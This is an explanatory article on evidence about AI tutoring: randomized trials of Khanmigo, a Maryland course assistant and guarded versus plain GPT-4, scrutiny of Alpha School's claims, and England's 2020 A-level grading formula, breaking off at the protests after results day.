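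Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasizes a larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He cites 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The researchers derived it from the second year alone. The average effect that year was 0.084 SD, but pupils in the assigned groups spent only about 61% of their terms in the remedial program, because many improved enough to leave. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14. This assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high. A district deciding whether to buy the program should expect an effect closer to the lower figures.

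Even a small gain may justify the cost, which Oreopoulos and Low put at about $15 per pupil per year, given that the schools were already staffing the sessions. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. It is less clear whether the AI contributed to any gain, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

To judge how much Khanmigo added, the researchers compared their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy without it. In that study, an hour of practice was worth 0.0047 SD on average, and up to 0.0086 SD in classes where pupils mastered the most skills per hour. An hour in the Tennessee trial was worth a similar amount, about 0.0072 SD, but that estimate is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.015 SD. Khanmigo could therefore have doubled the value of an hour's practice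 or added nothing. Pupils who are behind also tend to gain less per hour than others, so Khanmigo may have helped by closing that gap. Oreopoulos and Low think well-supervised practice is the more likely explanation, mainly because pupils used the tutor so little.

### How little pupils used the tutor

The researchers had message records for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil used it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages were short.

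| Messages to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk", and demands for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

These figures may make pupils look lazier than they were. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a pupil who types "48" when asked for the area of a rectangle is using it as intended. Still, pupils rarely asked their own questions, and in some off-task messages they requested jokes or an essay on the history of pizza.

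In January 2026, Khan Academy changed the site so that the chat window opened by default, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote in it, so access to the tutor was not the difficulty. Pupils who have just got a question wrong may not want to discuss it, particularly if they can move straight on to the next one. Khan told Chalkbeat that the study highlighted how much motivation matters. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to activate automatically during practice, which makes it more like Eedi, which opens a chat after a wrong answer.

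Barshay describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use teaching software as its makers intend. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Although the schools set time aside for it, nearly half of the pupils who were meant to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult sit with pupils to encourage them added one to four minutes. According to Oreopoulos and Low, it did not raise achievement, which is unsurprising with so little practice.

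A further experiment in Hamilton County came closer to isolating the AI's effect. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes how researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to a maths practice program with or without AI help, and varied whether pupils had to master a skill before moving on. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share correctly. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that a week later, pupils who had both the AI and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher on a test than pupils who had used conventional software. Oreopoulos, who led the experiment, said only that there were "hints" that the AI had some value. Still, the result suggests that an AI tutor helps more when pupils must keep working on a skill than when they can ignore the tutor and move on.

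### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who in each group would add the assistant. Fifteen of the 30 instructors did so in the autumn of 2025, and the trial covered 2,379 undergraduates. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated by then, and drew on materials the instructor had selected. It gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards them.

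Students whose instructors had the assistant got lower final grades. The difference was 0.37 SD among instructors teaching the same course. Across all courses, it was 0.27 SD in the first draft of the paper and 0.29 SD in a revised draft, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Students with access also visited the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation there, including quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for other students.

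Some of the drop in online activity could be harmless. A student who asks the assistant when an essay is due does not need to open the course page. But that would not explain a fall in completed quizzes and assignments.

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that the evidence does not support Liu and colleagues' main claims. Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science or technical courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on, so Bartanen doubts that the trial tested tutoring at all. This criticism is right, and Liu and colleagues say their findings concern the assistant as the university configured it.

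Bartanen's other main objection is that so little use could hardly have had such large effects, and arithmetic supports it. If the whole loss came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD each (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD, which is not credible. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access but did not use the assistant. Most of the difference must therefore have some other cause.

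The 0.90 SD drop in participation could still be a real effect of providing access. Students who see an official assistant on the course website may conclude that using AI for coursework is acceptable and turn to ChatGPT or another private tool instead. Instructors may also have taught differently once they knew students had the assistant. However, students in the comparison courses could use private AI tools too, so implied permission would have had to change behaviour a great deal to cause a drop that large.

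The other possibility is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. A final grade depends partly on how an instructor sets and marks the work, and online participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions the instructor puts online. Having thousands of students does little to average out differences between 30 instructors. Suppose, with an invented figure, that average grades under different instructors of the same course normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, measured on the same scale as the students' grades. The typical chance difference between two groups of 15 instructors is then:

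0.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.18 SD

On that assumption, a gap of 0.29 SD or more would appear about one time in nine even if the assistant had no effect. If instructors varied by only 0.3, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred. Treating all 2,379 students as independent would wrongly put the typical chance difference at about 0.04 SD, making a gap of 0.29 SD look almost impossible without a real effect.

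In the revised draft, Liu and colleagues report that the loss across all courses is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for the loss of 0.37 SD, but that comparison excludes instructors whose courses were merely similar, which leaves fewer than 30 instructors. The larger loss among first-generation students is based on the same small set of instructors. The trial therefore gives some reason to worry about adding an AI assistant to a course, but very little evidence about what happens to students who use one.

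Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, commissioned and co-authored the study. She told Palmer (2026), "We don't have clear findings from the study" (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider release on hold. That seems sensible even if chance explains the lower grades, because the trial gave no sign that the assistant helped.

### How answers can replace effort

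The students who used Maryland's assistant mostly asked it for information, explanations or solutions, which made up 73.8% of their requests. Another 11.3% concerned practice and test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The best evidence that getting answers can reduce learning comes from the Turkish high-school experiment that influenced Eedi's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version restricted to the kind of guidance a tutor gives, or without AI. All of them later sat an exam without help.

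| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Score in practice | Score in the later exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | Higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded GPT-4 | Higher | No significant difference |

The 17% figure appears in The Machine Herald's *AI Tutoring Reaches the Classroom at Scale* (2026), and Oreopoulos and Low likewise report that the guarded version avoided the harm. Christensen and Donohue (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduced the pattern in a simulation, but it is not independent evidence because it was modelled on the original trial.

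The likely explanation is that deciding how to solve one equation prepares a pupil for the next. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, a pupil must decide to subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3. A plain chatbot makes those decisions for the pupil, who can copy down x = 5 and get full marks on the exercise without practising. A guarded tutor might ask how to remove the 5, which leaves at least part of the decision to the pupil.

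This makes practice scores a poor guide to learning. A teacher who saw only the homework marks would think plain GPT-4 was working, and the pupils might think so too. In that experiment, the guarded version prevented the harm by withholding answers. It also raised practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils without AI.

Copying answers from the assistant may have hurt a few students in Maryland, but it probably does not explain the lower average grade. If students had been getting their homework answers from the assistant, as in the Turkish study, homework scores should have risen while exam results fell. Liu and colleagues found that homework scores either did not change or fell. Grades also fell among students who never opened the assistant, which copying from it cannot explain.

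### What separates the gains from the loss

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | The teacher | Software, with the pupil free to ignore the tutor | The student |
| Answers | Mostly withheld | Withheld | Given by default |
| What the tool displaces | Half of ordinary maths lessons | Worksheets, teacher-led practice and other software | Possibly online coursework and questions to instructors |
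| Use | About 15 hours in one term | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with little use of the tutor | 15% of students at least once |
| Result | +0.258 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.27 to −0.37 SD |

The trials also differed in the age of the students, the subjects and the AI models, so comparing them cannot prove which difference mattered. The clearest conclusion is that setting the task affects whether students use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers still chose the topic and opening question but delegated the conversation that followed, and pupils took part because the conversation was the lesson. In Maryland, instructors chose the materials, but students decided whether to ask the tutor anything, and most never did.

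Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor, in Arizona, where teachers chose the problems. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, well above the usual 5%. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. But pupils were not assigned at random, so those who used Goblins more may have been keener on maths. Two problems a week is also a modest target, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

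Withholding answers works better when the tutor is part of the task. In Sierra Leone, conversations aimed at getting a solution made up 25% of messages in the first week and 6% in the last, according to Google, which used another Gemini model to classify them. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, so pupils may have learned that asking for the answer was pointless. Pupils in Tennessee could learn the same thing about Khanmigo, but they could also ignore it and carry on with the exercises. Pupils have more reason to avoid a tutor that withholds answers, because using it takes more effort than using one that supplies them.

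Differences in what the tool replaced may explain much of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. An hour with Gemini raised scores by about 0.016 SD, roughly twice the gain from an hour on Khan Academy, though the hours are not strictly comparable because one figure is based on lesson attendance and the other on logged practice. Pupils in the Sierra Leone comparison classes made almost no measurable progress during the term, while most of the Tennessee schools were already using maths software in their remedial sessions, so the same tutor would have had more room to raise scores in Port Loko than in Hamilton County.

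In Maryland, the assistant may have replaced some contact with instructors. Students who used it were more likely than non-users in the same courses to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. Fewer emails about deadlines would benefit everyone, but instructors learn what the class finds hard from questions about the material. If students take those questions to the assistant instead, instructors may not discover what they have misunderstood until marking the exam.

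## Schools where software teaches and adults coach

In the Sierra Leone trial, a teacher still chose the topic, opened the lesson and led the discussion at the end. Alpha School, a chain of private schools in the United States, has nobody in that role. Software teaches the academic subjects, while adults called guides motivate the pupils and run the rest of the day. MacKenzie Price co-founded the school in Austin, Texas, in 2014. By October 2026, it had about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). Fees are $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (Axios, 2026).

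### A day at Alpha

*What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes a typical school day. It starts shortly before 9 a.m. with a group activity. Pupils then put on headsets and work at laptops through four half-hour sessions, in maths, science, social studies and language, followed by 20 minutes on skills such as taking tests. They have no textbooks or homework. In the afternoon they attend workshops on subjects such as personal finance and communication. Wexler, in *The Alpha School Debate*, mentions juggling, assembling IKEA furniture and, in at least one case, running an Airbnb. High-school pupils in Austin work on longer "masterpiece" projects, according to Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education*.

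The advertised two hours of academic work may be closer to three. A parent who reviewed the school favourably in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* wrote that most children started between 9 and 9.30 and worked until noon or 12.30.

Price told Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, that Alpha uses AI for "personalized lesson plans and assessments, not chatbots". The software sets each pupil exercises, records how long they pause and whether they seem to be guessing, and builds a profile of them over months. Alpha School's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pupils must reach 90% mastery of a concept before moving on, and that a second-grader who is ready for fifth-grade maths can study it. The parent in Astral Codex Ten found no generative AI in the pupils' platform and likened it to a "turbocharged spreadsheet checklist". But even with a simple rule like the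 90% threshold, the software makes a decision that a teacher would otherwise make.

| Decision | Who makes it at Alpha |
|---|---|
| What to study next, and at what level | Software |
| Whether the pupil has understood | Software, using the 90% threshold |
| Marking and feedback on academic work | Software |
| What to do about a pupil who is stuck | Software sets more practice; the guide encourages |
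| Which rewards will motivate this pupil | Guide |
| What happens in the workshops | Guide |

Guides earn at least $100,000 a year and do not need a teaching licence. Alpha says their job is to get to know each child, build the child's confidence and find out what motivates them. Pupils who meet their goals can earn time outside or "Alphas", a school currency that buys prizes. Alpha told CNN that it also has qualified specialists for handwriting, reading and pupils with particular learning needs.

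This is a high degree of delegation, because nobody approves each exercise before a pupil sees it and a confused pupil has little chance of turning to a human who knows the subject. Jennifer Gabler, a former maths teacher whose three children attend Alpha and have done well there, told Serfaty and colleagues that the school wants "zero teaching" from its staff. When a pupil is stuck, she said, the guide encourages them to work it out, often with a YouTube link or a Google search. She would like a teacher who knows the material to be able to step in.

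The lack of such a teacher matters most when the software is wrong. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports that, according to internal documents, some of Alpha's AI-generated lessons did "more harm than good". Alpha strongly disputed the report's claims in a statement appended to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). Whatever the true rate of bad lessons, Alpha's guides are not there to correct errors before a pupil reads them, as Eedi's expert tutors could when checking messages.

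### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha says its pupils rank in the top 1–2% nationally and frequently learn twice as fast as average. Wexler also reports an average score of 1470 on the SAT, the American university entrance test, which has a maximum of 1600. The claim about speed rests on MAP Growth, a test that adapts its difficulty to the pupil. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains the calculation:

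growth multiple = points gained ÷ median gain of similar pupils nationally

A third-grader with average reading might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter, so one who gains 14 has "2x growth". This measure works reasonably well for young children, but older pupils' scores rise so slowly that the multiple becomes almost meaningless. A ninth-grader at the 90th percentile in reading is expected to gain only 0.23 points in a school year, so a gain of 2 points, which is within normal random variation, counts as nearly nine times the expected growth.

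Averaging such multiples is even more misleading, and Piper cites an Alpha parent, Peter Naimoli, who alleges that the school does this. Suppose the third-grader gains the expected 7 points and the ninth-grader gains 2. The average of their multiples is about 4.8, but their combined gain of 9 points is only 1.2 times the 7.23 expected under the test's norms.

The New York Times examined Alpha's internal data in October 2026. Arshad reports that 42% of pupils met the "2x" goal in both maths and reading. About half of pupils in kindergarten to eighth grade missed it in maths, and about a fifth missed it in reading. In *The future of education isn't here*, Riley (2026) argues that these figures show Alpha's claim is false, and they do contradict advertising that promises double speed to everyone.

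However, they do not show that Alpha's pupils learn slowly, because most pupils elsewhere would miss the target too. Suppose third-graders' gains vary around the expected 7 points with a standard deviation of 7 (an invented figure). Only about 16% would gain 14 or more, so a school where half the pupils did would be doing very well. With the same standard deviation, almost half of those strong ninth-grade readers would double their expected growth by luck, since they need only 0.46 points. Interpreting the 42% requires knowing what share of similar pupils at other schools reach the same mark.

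### Separating the school from its pupils

Alpha charges fees of up to $75,000, which makes it hard to find similar pupils elsewhere for comparison. About a fifth of its private-school pupils scored at or below the national median in maths in autumn 2025, compared with half of pupils nationally. Alpha's teaching may explain some of that difference, but so may the kind of families who can afford the fees. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American (*Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*) that the scores may reflect "who's attending the school".

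Measuring growth instead of final scores removes only part of the problem. Libby Hills, who runs an education technology research firm, pointed out to Krudy and Miller that Alpha's comparisons adjust only for scores at the start of the autumn term. Two children with the same score in September may differ in ambition and in how much help they get at home. Alpha also offers large prizes for doing well on the tests, which could raise scores by making students try harder on the day. Justin Reich, who directs a teaching laboratory at MIT, suggests comparing Alpha with other expensive private schools. That would be fairer, though assigning places by lottery would allow a better comparison.

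No such study exists. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told CNN that Alpha refuses to allow independent research. Alpha replied that it had hired leading learning scientists to assess its outcomes and that outside critics were unfamiliar with its approach.

Schools that charge no fees provide a partial check. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared state test results at two of them with what Alpha's leaders had projected or reported. One, Unbound Academy, is an online school in Arizona built on Alpha's platform. The other, Texas Preparatory School, was an existing school in Austin that adopted the platform.

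| School and measure | Alpha's leaders | State tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound, proficient in English | 65% projected | 28% |
| Unbound, proficient in maths | 60% projected | 10% |
| Texas Preparatory, passing state exams | 50% to 60% reported | 21% |

At Texas Preparatory, 19% of pupils were passing before Alpha arrived, so that share barely changed, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. But the school was already facing closure, and partway through the partnership the state decided to shut it. Unbound's figures are preliminary, come from its first year, and have no comparison group. Its pupils also study at home rather than alongside classmates and guides. It is hard to judge from these results how much the software teaches, but they are good evidence that Alpha's leaders cannot predict how well it will work for pupils unlike those at their private campuses.

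The private campuses give some reason to expect this. Only 37% of the pupils who started at or below the national median in maths met the "2x" goal by winter. Weaker pupils also gained least from Gemini in Sierra Leone.

Research on similar software is somewhat more encouraging. Scientific American describes a randomized experiment at Harvard in which physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in an active-learning class. It also cites a review of 28 studies of school pupils that found generally positive effects from AI-driven tutoring systems, but a negligible advantage over simpler software that also kept pupils active. Kelly Miller, a professor who helped run the Harvard experiment, thinks Alpha's approach is better than what most schools offer, but in her own teaching she uses AI to cover the basics so that students can do harder work with her in person.

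### Families who left

The most detailed complaints come from Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas. Serfaty and colleagues saw documents from 2023–24 in which about half a dozen families objected to the teaching and to the anxiety that the learning targets caused. Parents said children stayed up late or logged extra hours to improve their daily figures. Jessica Lopez withdrew her two daughters in 2024, although on paper they had met their targets. She says they had lost their curiosity and turned out to be behind when they moved to a public school.

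Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety, and says Brownsville then used a "confusing and ineffective" mixture of home and school learning that is nothing like the present model. Gabler's children attend the same campus, and she says her youngest went "from zero to 100" in reading within five weeks. A few families' accounts of an early version of a school cannot establish how common such problems are now, but Arshad also cites later reports in Wired of pupils working late into the night.

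The complaints do point to a weakness in how Alpha divides the work. A teacher who sees a child in tears over fractions can decide that the target is wrong and try something else. At Alpha, the software sets the work and the guide's job is to motivate the child to finish it. Unless guides can overrule the software, a good guide may get a child to work harder towards the wrong target.

### How states have ruled

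Alpha has tried to enter the public system through charter schools, which receive public money but are privately run and need official approval. By March 2026 it had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved its application.

Pennsylvania's education department turned down Unbound in January 2025. It found "no evidence of sustainable support" for the school and called the AI teaching model untested, according to Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025). Arkansas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Utah also refused. A North Carolina board member thought two hours was "not nearly enough" for the required subjects. In Utah, Alpha's representatives admitted they had not checked the state's curriculum standards, and an official worried that guides would act more like "a life coach" than a teacher. Most of these are outcome reasons, which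 better evidence could answer. The worry about losing teachers may be partly a process reason, which test scores alone would not settle.

Such a ruling may do little to limit the software's use, as happened in Texas. The State Board of Education there rejected Alpha's charter by 10 votes to 3 in the summer of 2025, citing teaching by AI, screen time and doubts about the test scores. Churchill (2026), in *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*, reports that within three months the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, was discussing the software's use in ordinary public schools. At least three Texas districts now use it. Most of Alpha's private campuses in Texas have also joined the state's new voucher programme, which helps parents pay private school fees. The state comptroller admits schools based only on their location, accreditation, years of operation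 and use of annual standardised tests, so the board's objections to software as a teacher did not affect their admission.

### Why belonging might affect learning

Much of the argument that belonging helps pupils learn is about effort. Schoolwork is often dull or embarrassing, and a pupil who feels known has more reason to turn up, admit confusion and try again. It is easier to walk away from software than from an adult who will ask about it the next day. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a boy in New Mexico who refused to start as soon as he saw Amira, an AI reading tutor with a purple-haired avatar.

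Classmates matter too. Reich told CNN that the school experiences people value most are "more orchestral than individual". When every pupil moves at a different pace, perhaps no two are reading the same story or stuck on the same problem, so they have less to discuss. Alpha replies that its afternoons are full of group projects and that its pupils socialise more than most. That could be true, in which case pupils get their sense of belonging outside academic lessons but have no less of it.

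It has also meant that the adult who knows the child does not teach the subject. This might help, because pupils may speak more freely to someone who does not mark their work. But teachers get to know pupils partly through that work. A teacher who reads a girl's essays for a year learns what she finds funny and which arguments she avoids. A guide can learn that she is shy and likes laser tag, but is less likely to know how she thinks.

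Surveys can measure whether pupils feel connected to their teachers, but they cannot easily show whether AI has changed this. If heavy users of AI feel more distant, the AI may have replaced conversations with teachers, or pupils who already felt ignored may have turned to AI. Schools with too few staff may also both buy more software and know their pupils less well. Asking pupils whether AI has made them feel less connected only partly helps, because they have to guess how they would have felt without it. In a randomized trial, researchers could ask pupils with and without AI the same questions about belonging at the end. The lower online participation in the Maryland trial doesn't show that students felt less connected, since a student can skip discussion posts and still feel close to an instructor.

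### Whether someone must stand behind the words

Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, an essay on university teaching, argues that education is a social relationship. A good teacher demonstrates how to build an argument, but she also holds herself to a standard in front of her students, expects them to meet it, and is confident they can. Students work partly because they do not want to disappoint her. Software can write "I know you can do this", but on this view the words motivate students only if someone means them. The essay compares this with therapy, citing the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned in the 1970s that patients would know there was no real acceptance behind his chatbot's replies.

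If this is a claim about motivation, it depends on what pupils believe. A student who wrongly thought a person had written the machine's praise might work just as hard. In the study of computer science students mentioned earlier, participants were responding to the tutor they thought was human. But few parents would want a school to raise motivation by lying about who had read their child's essay. Their objection is a process reason. It would stand even if the lie worked, because the child is owed either real regard or honesty about its absence.

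In *AI Can Serve as a Morally Responsible Writing Tutor*, Thompson (2026) argues against the claim in the title with a thought experiment called the Tutoring Test. A student types questions about an essay to a human tutor and to an AI called Righter, and both send identical replies for an hour. The assignment forbids feedback on the thesis statement, but the student asks for some and both tutors give it. The instructor could reasonably confront the human tutor, report her or ask her to reflect on what she did, but it would be absurd to do the same to Righter. Thompson concludes that Righter is not really a tutor, because only a moral agent can be responsible for the help it gives.

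The test gives good reason to think that responsibility does not depend on the words alone. It gives weaker support for the claim that effective tutoring requires moral agency, since the student received the same help from both tutors and could not tell them apart. Thompson adds that human tutors notice when a student is exhausted, weigh the purpose of a rule, and sometimes refuse to bend it. Those are real advantages, but the thought experiment ruled out such differences in behaviour, and better software might acquire some of these advantages.

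A pupil can ask a human tutor to answer for what the tutor did. Alpha has adults who could do this, but it has divided the responsibility among them. The guide, who knows the child, did not choose the lesson, and the people who designed the software can explain how it chooses lessons but have probably never met the child. If a girl asks why she must repeat a unit for the third time, the guide may not be able to tell her, much as Kozlovski's hiring executive could not explain his own decision.

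### Pupils without such a teacher

Many pupils have no teacher like the one in the Western University essay. Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, told Scientific American that the quality of teaching often varies more within a school than between schools, and that parents would not tolerate such variation among doctors. "You can't scale good teaching," he said, whereas a company can update software in every classroom at once. The argument is strong in places like Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, although Alpha has the least evidence about children in such places. The argument is weaker as a defence of Alpha's own campuses, because families who can pay $75,000 a year can usually find good teachers.

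Some pupils will ask a machine what they would not ask a person. The Western University essay concedes this for a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher, and it is probably also true of a 14-year-old who still cannot multiply fractions. Price told officials in Utah that an AI tutor is "infinitely patient". Using one also spares pupils the reaction of a teacher or classmate. But software that records every pause and guess is not fully private, because it keeps a fuller record of their mistakes than any teacher would.

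Alpha's main reply is that software frees adults to mentor. Teachers spend many hours marking and repeating explanations, and a school that spent those hours talking with pupils instead could increase belonging while delegating most of the teaching. Alpha pays well for guides whose whole job is to know the pupils, but a public school under pressure to save money could use the same software to employ fewer adults. The software may also free less time than promised. Mike Miles, the superintendent in Houston, where two public schools are trying it, told the New York Times that pupils spent longer on the apps than planned and had less time for other activities.

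## Exam grades set by formula in England in 2020, and machine marking since

If Alpha's software wrongly records that a pupil has not mastered fractions, the pupil only does more practice, but a wrong A-level grade can lose a pupil a university place. English pupils usually take A-levels at 18, most often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities make offers that depend on them. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, needed another way to grade about 718,000 A-level entries. It used a statistical formula that involved no AI and that a patient teacher could work through by hand.

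### How the formula worked

Teachers used homework, coursework and mock exams to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020).

Ministers wanted results broadly in line with earlier years, so in all but the smaller classes Ofqual used teachers' rankings of their pupils and set the predicted grades aside. The predictions for 2020 were implausibly generous. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a "good day". Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, also cites research showing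 that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades.

To decide how many pupils in a class would get each grade, Ofqual started from the school's past results and adjusted them:

P = c + r × (q − p)

| Symbol | Meaning, for one subject at one school and one grade |
|---|---|
| P | Share of this year's class to receive that grade or higher |
| c | Share of the school's pupils in 2017–2019 who achieved that grade or higher |
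| q | Share of this year's class that would achieve it if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results (exams taken at 16) |
| p | The same expected share for the school's pupils in 2017–2019 |
| r | Share of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in 2017–2019, whichever is lower |

The difference q − p shows how much stronger or weaker this year's class is than earlier ones. In Ofqual's own example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had got at least a B. This year's class had slightly better GCSE results, which added 4.8 percentage points, so P was 47.5%. In a class of 35, the top 17 pupils in the teachers' ranking would get a B or better. The pupil ranked last would get a U, because a few of the school's past pupils had failed. Finally, exam boards compared the national totals with a national prediction and changed the grades of some pupils close to a grade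 boundary.

### A strong pupil at a weak school

An invented class of 20 shows how this could affect one pupil. In the previous three years, nobody at the school got an A or A* in the subject, and 10% got a B. Those earlier pupils all had middling GCSE results, as do 19 of this year's class. The twentieth, Maya, has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*. All the GCSE records are available, so r is 1.

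In an example table in Ofqual's report, a pupil in the top tenth has a 36.1% chance of an A*, and a pupil in the fifth tenth has a 0.5% chance. So for an A*, p is 0.5% and q is (19 × 0.5% + 36.1%) ÷ 20, or about 2.3%.

| Grade or higher | c | p | q | P | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.36, rounded to 0 |
| A | 0% | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 0.72, rounded to 1 |
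| B | 10% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 13.4% | 2.7, rounded to 3 |

The class gets no A*, so Maya gets an A unless the final national adjustment raises her grade. Her GCSE results added about a third of an A* to the class's allowance, and the school's past results added nothing more, so the total did not round up to one. Better work would not have helped, because she was already ranked first.

Other people's records could have changed her grade, though. If one classmate's GCSE results had been as good as hers, the class would have been due 0.71 of an A*, which rounds up to one, and Maya would have received it. If 40% of the earlier pupils had lacked usable GCSE records, r would have been 0.6, the class would have been due only 0.43 of an A, and Maya would have got a B.

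Schools that had been improving faced a similar limit, as the model did not account for trends of improvement. After a consultation, Ofqual had decided to leave such trends out because it thought including them risked unfairness.

### The exception for small classes

Three or four past results are a poor guide to anything, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size with a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of this year's entry and the total entry in the earlier years:

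size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ entry this year + 0.5 ÷ entry in earlier years)

If a class's calculated size was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended them with the formula's grades, and above 15 it used the formula alone. A class of 3 at a school with 9 earlier entrants had a size of 4.5, so its pupils kept their teachers' grades. Maya's class, with 60 earlier entrants, had a size of 30, so Ofqual used only the formula.

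Because teachers had been generous, pupils in small classes did well. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough pupils to keep their teachers' grades outright, compared with 9% in maths. The share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in maths.

Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose most.

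| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The number of top grades rose by about a tenth at both private schools and comprehensives. The absolute rise was larger at private schools because they started with more than twice as many top grades. The colleges, which often teach large groups, gained almost nothing by either measure.

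Ofqual had foreseen that pupils in small classes would benefit. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national total steady, but rejected this because it would have penalised pupils in large classes for the generous grades given to others. Rejecting it was probably the better choice. But pupils compete for university places, so those in large classes could still lose out to pupils who had kept their teachers' grades.

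### Results day, appeals and the reversal

When pupils received their grades on 13 August 2020, the process had lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 25,000 entries (3.5%) fell by two grades or more. In *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020), the Department for Education objected to the claim that 40% of pupils had been "downgraded", arguing that teachers' grades were only ever meant to be one part of the process. Nobody had yet been awarded the higher grades, but some pupils needed them to meet the conditions of their university offers.

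Around 300 people protested in Westminster, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Hundreds of UK A-level students protest over results downgrades*. One of them, an 18-year-old who had grown up in care, lost a scholarship to study medicine because her grades had dropped from A*AA to BCC.

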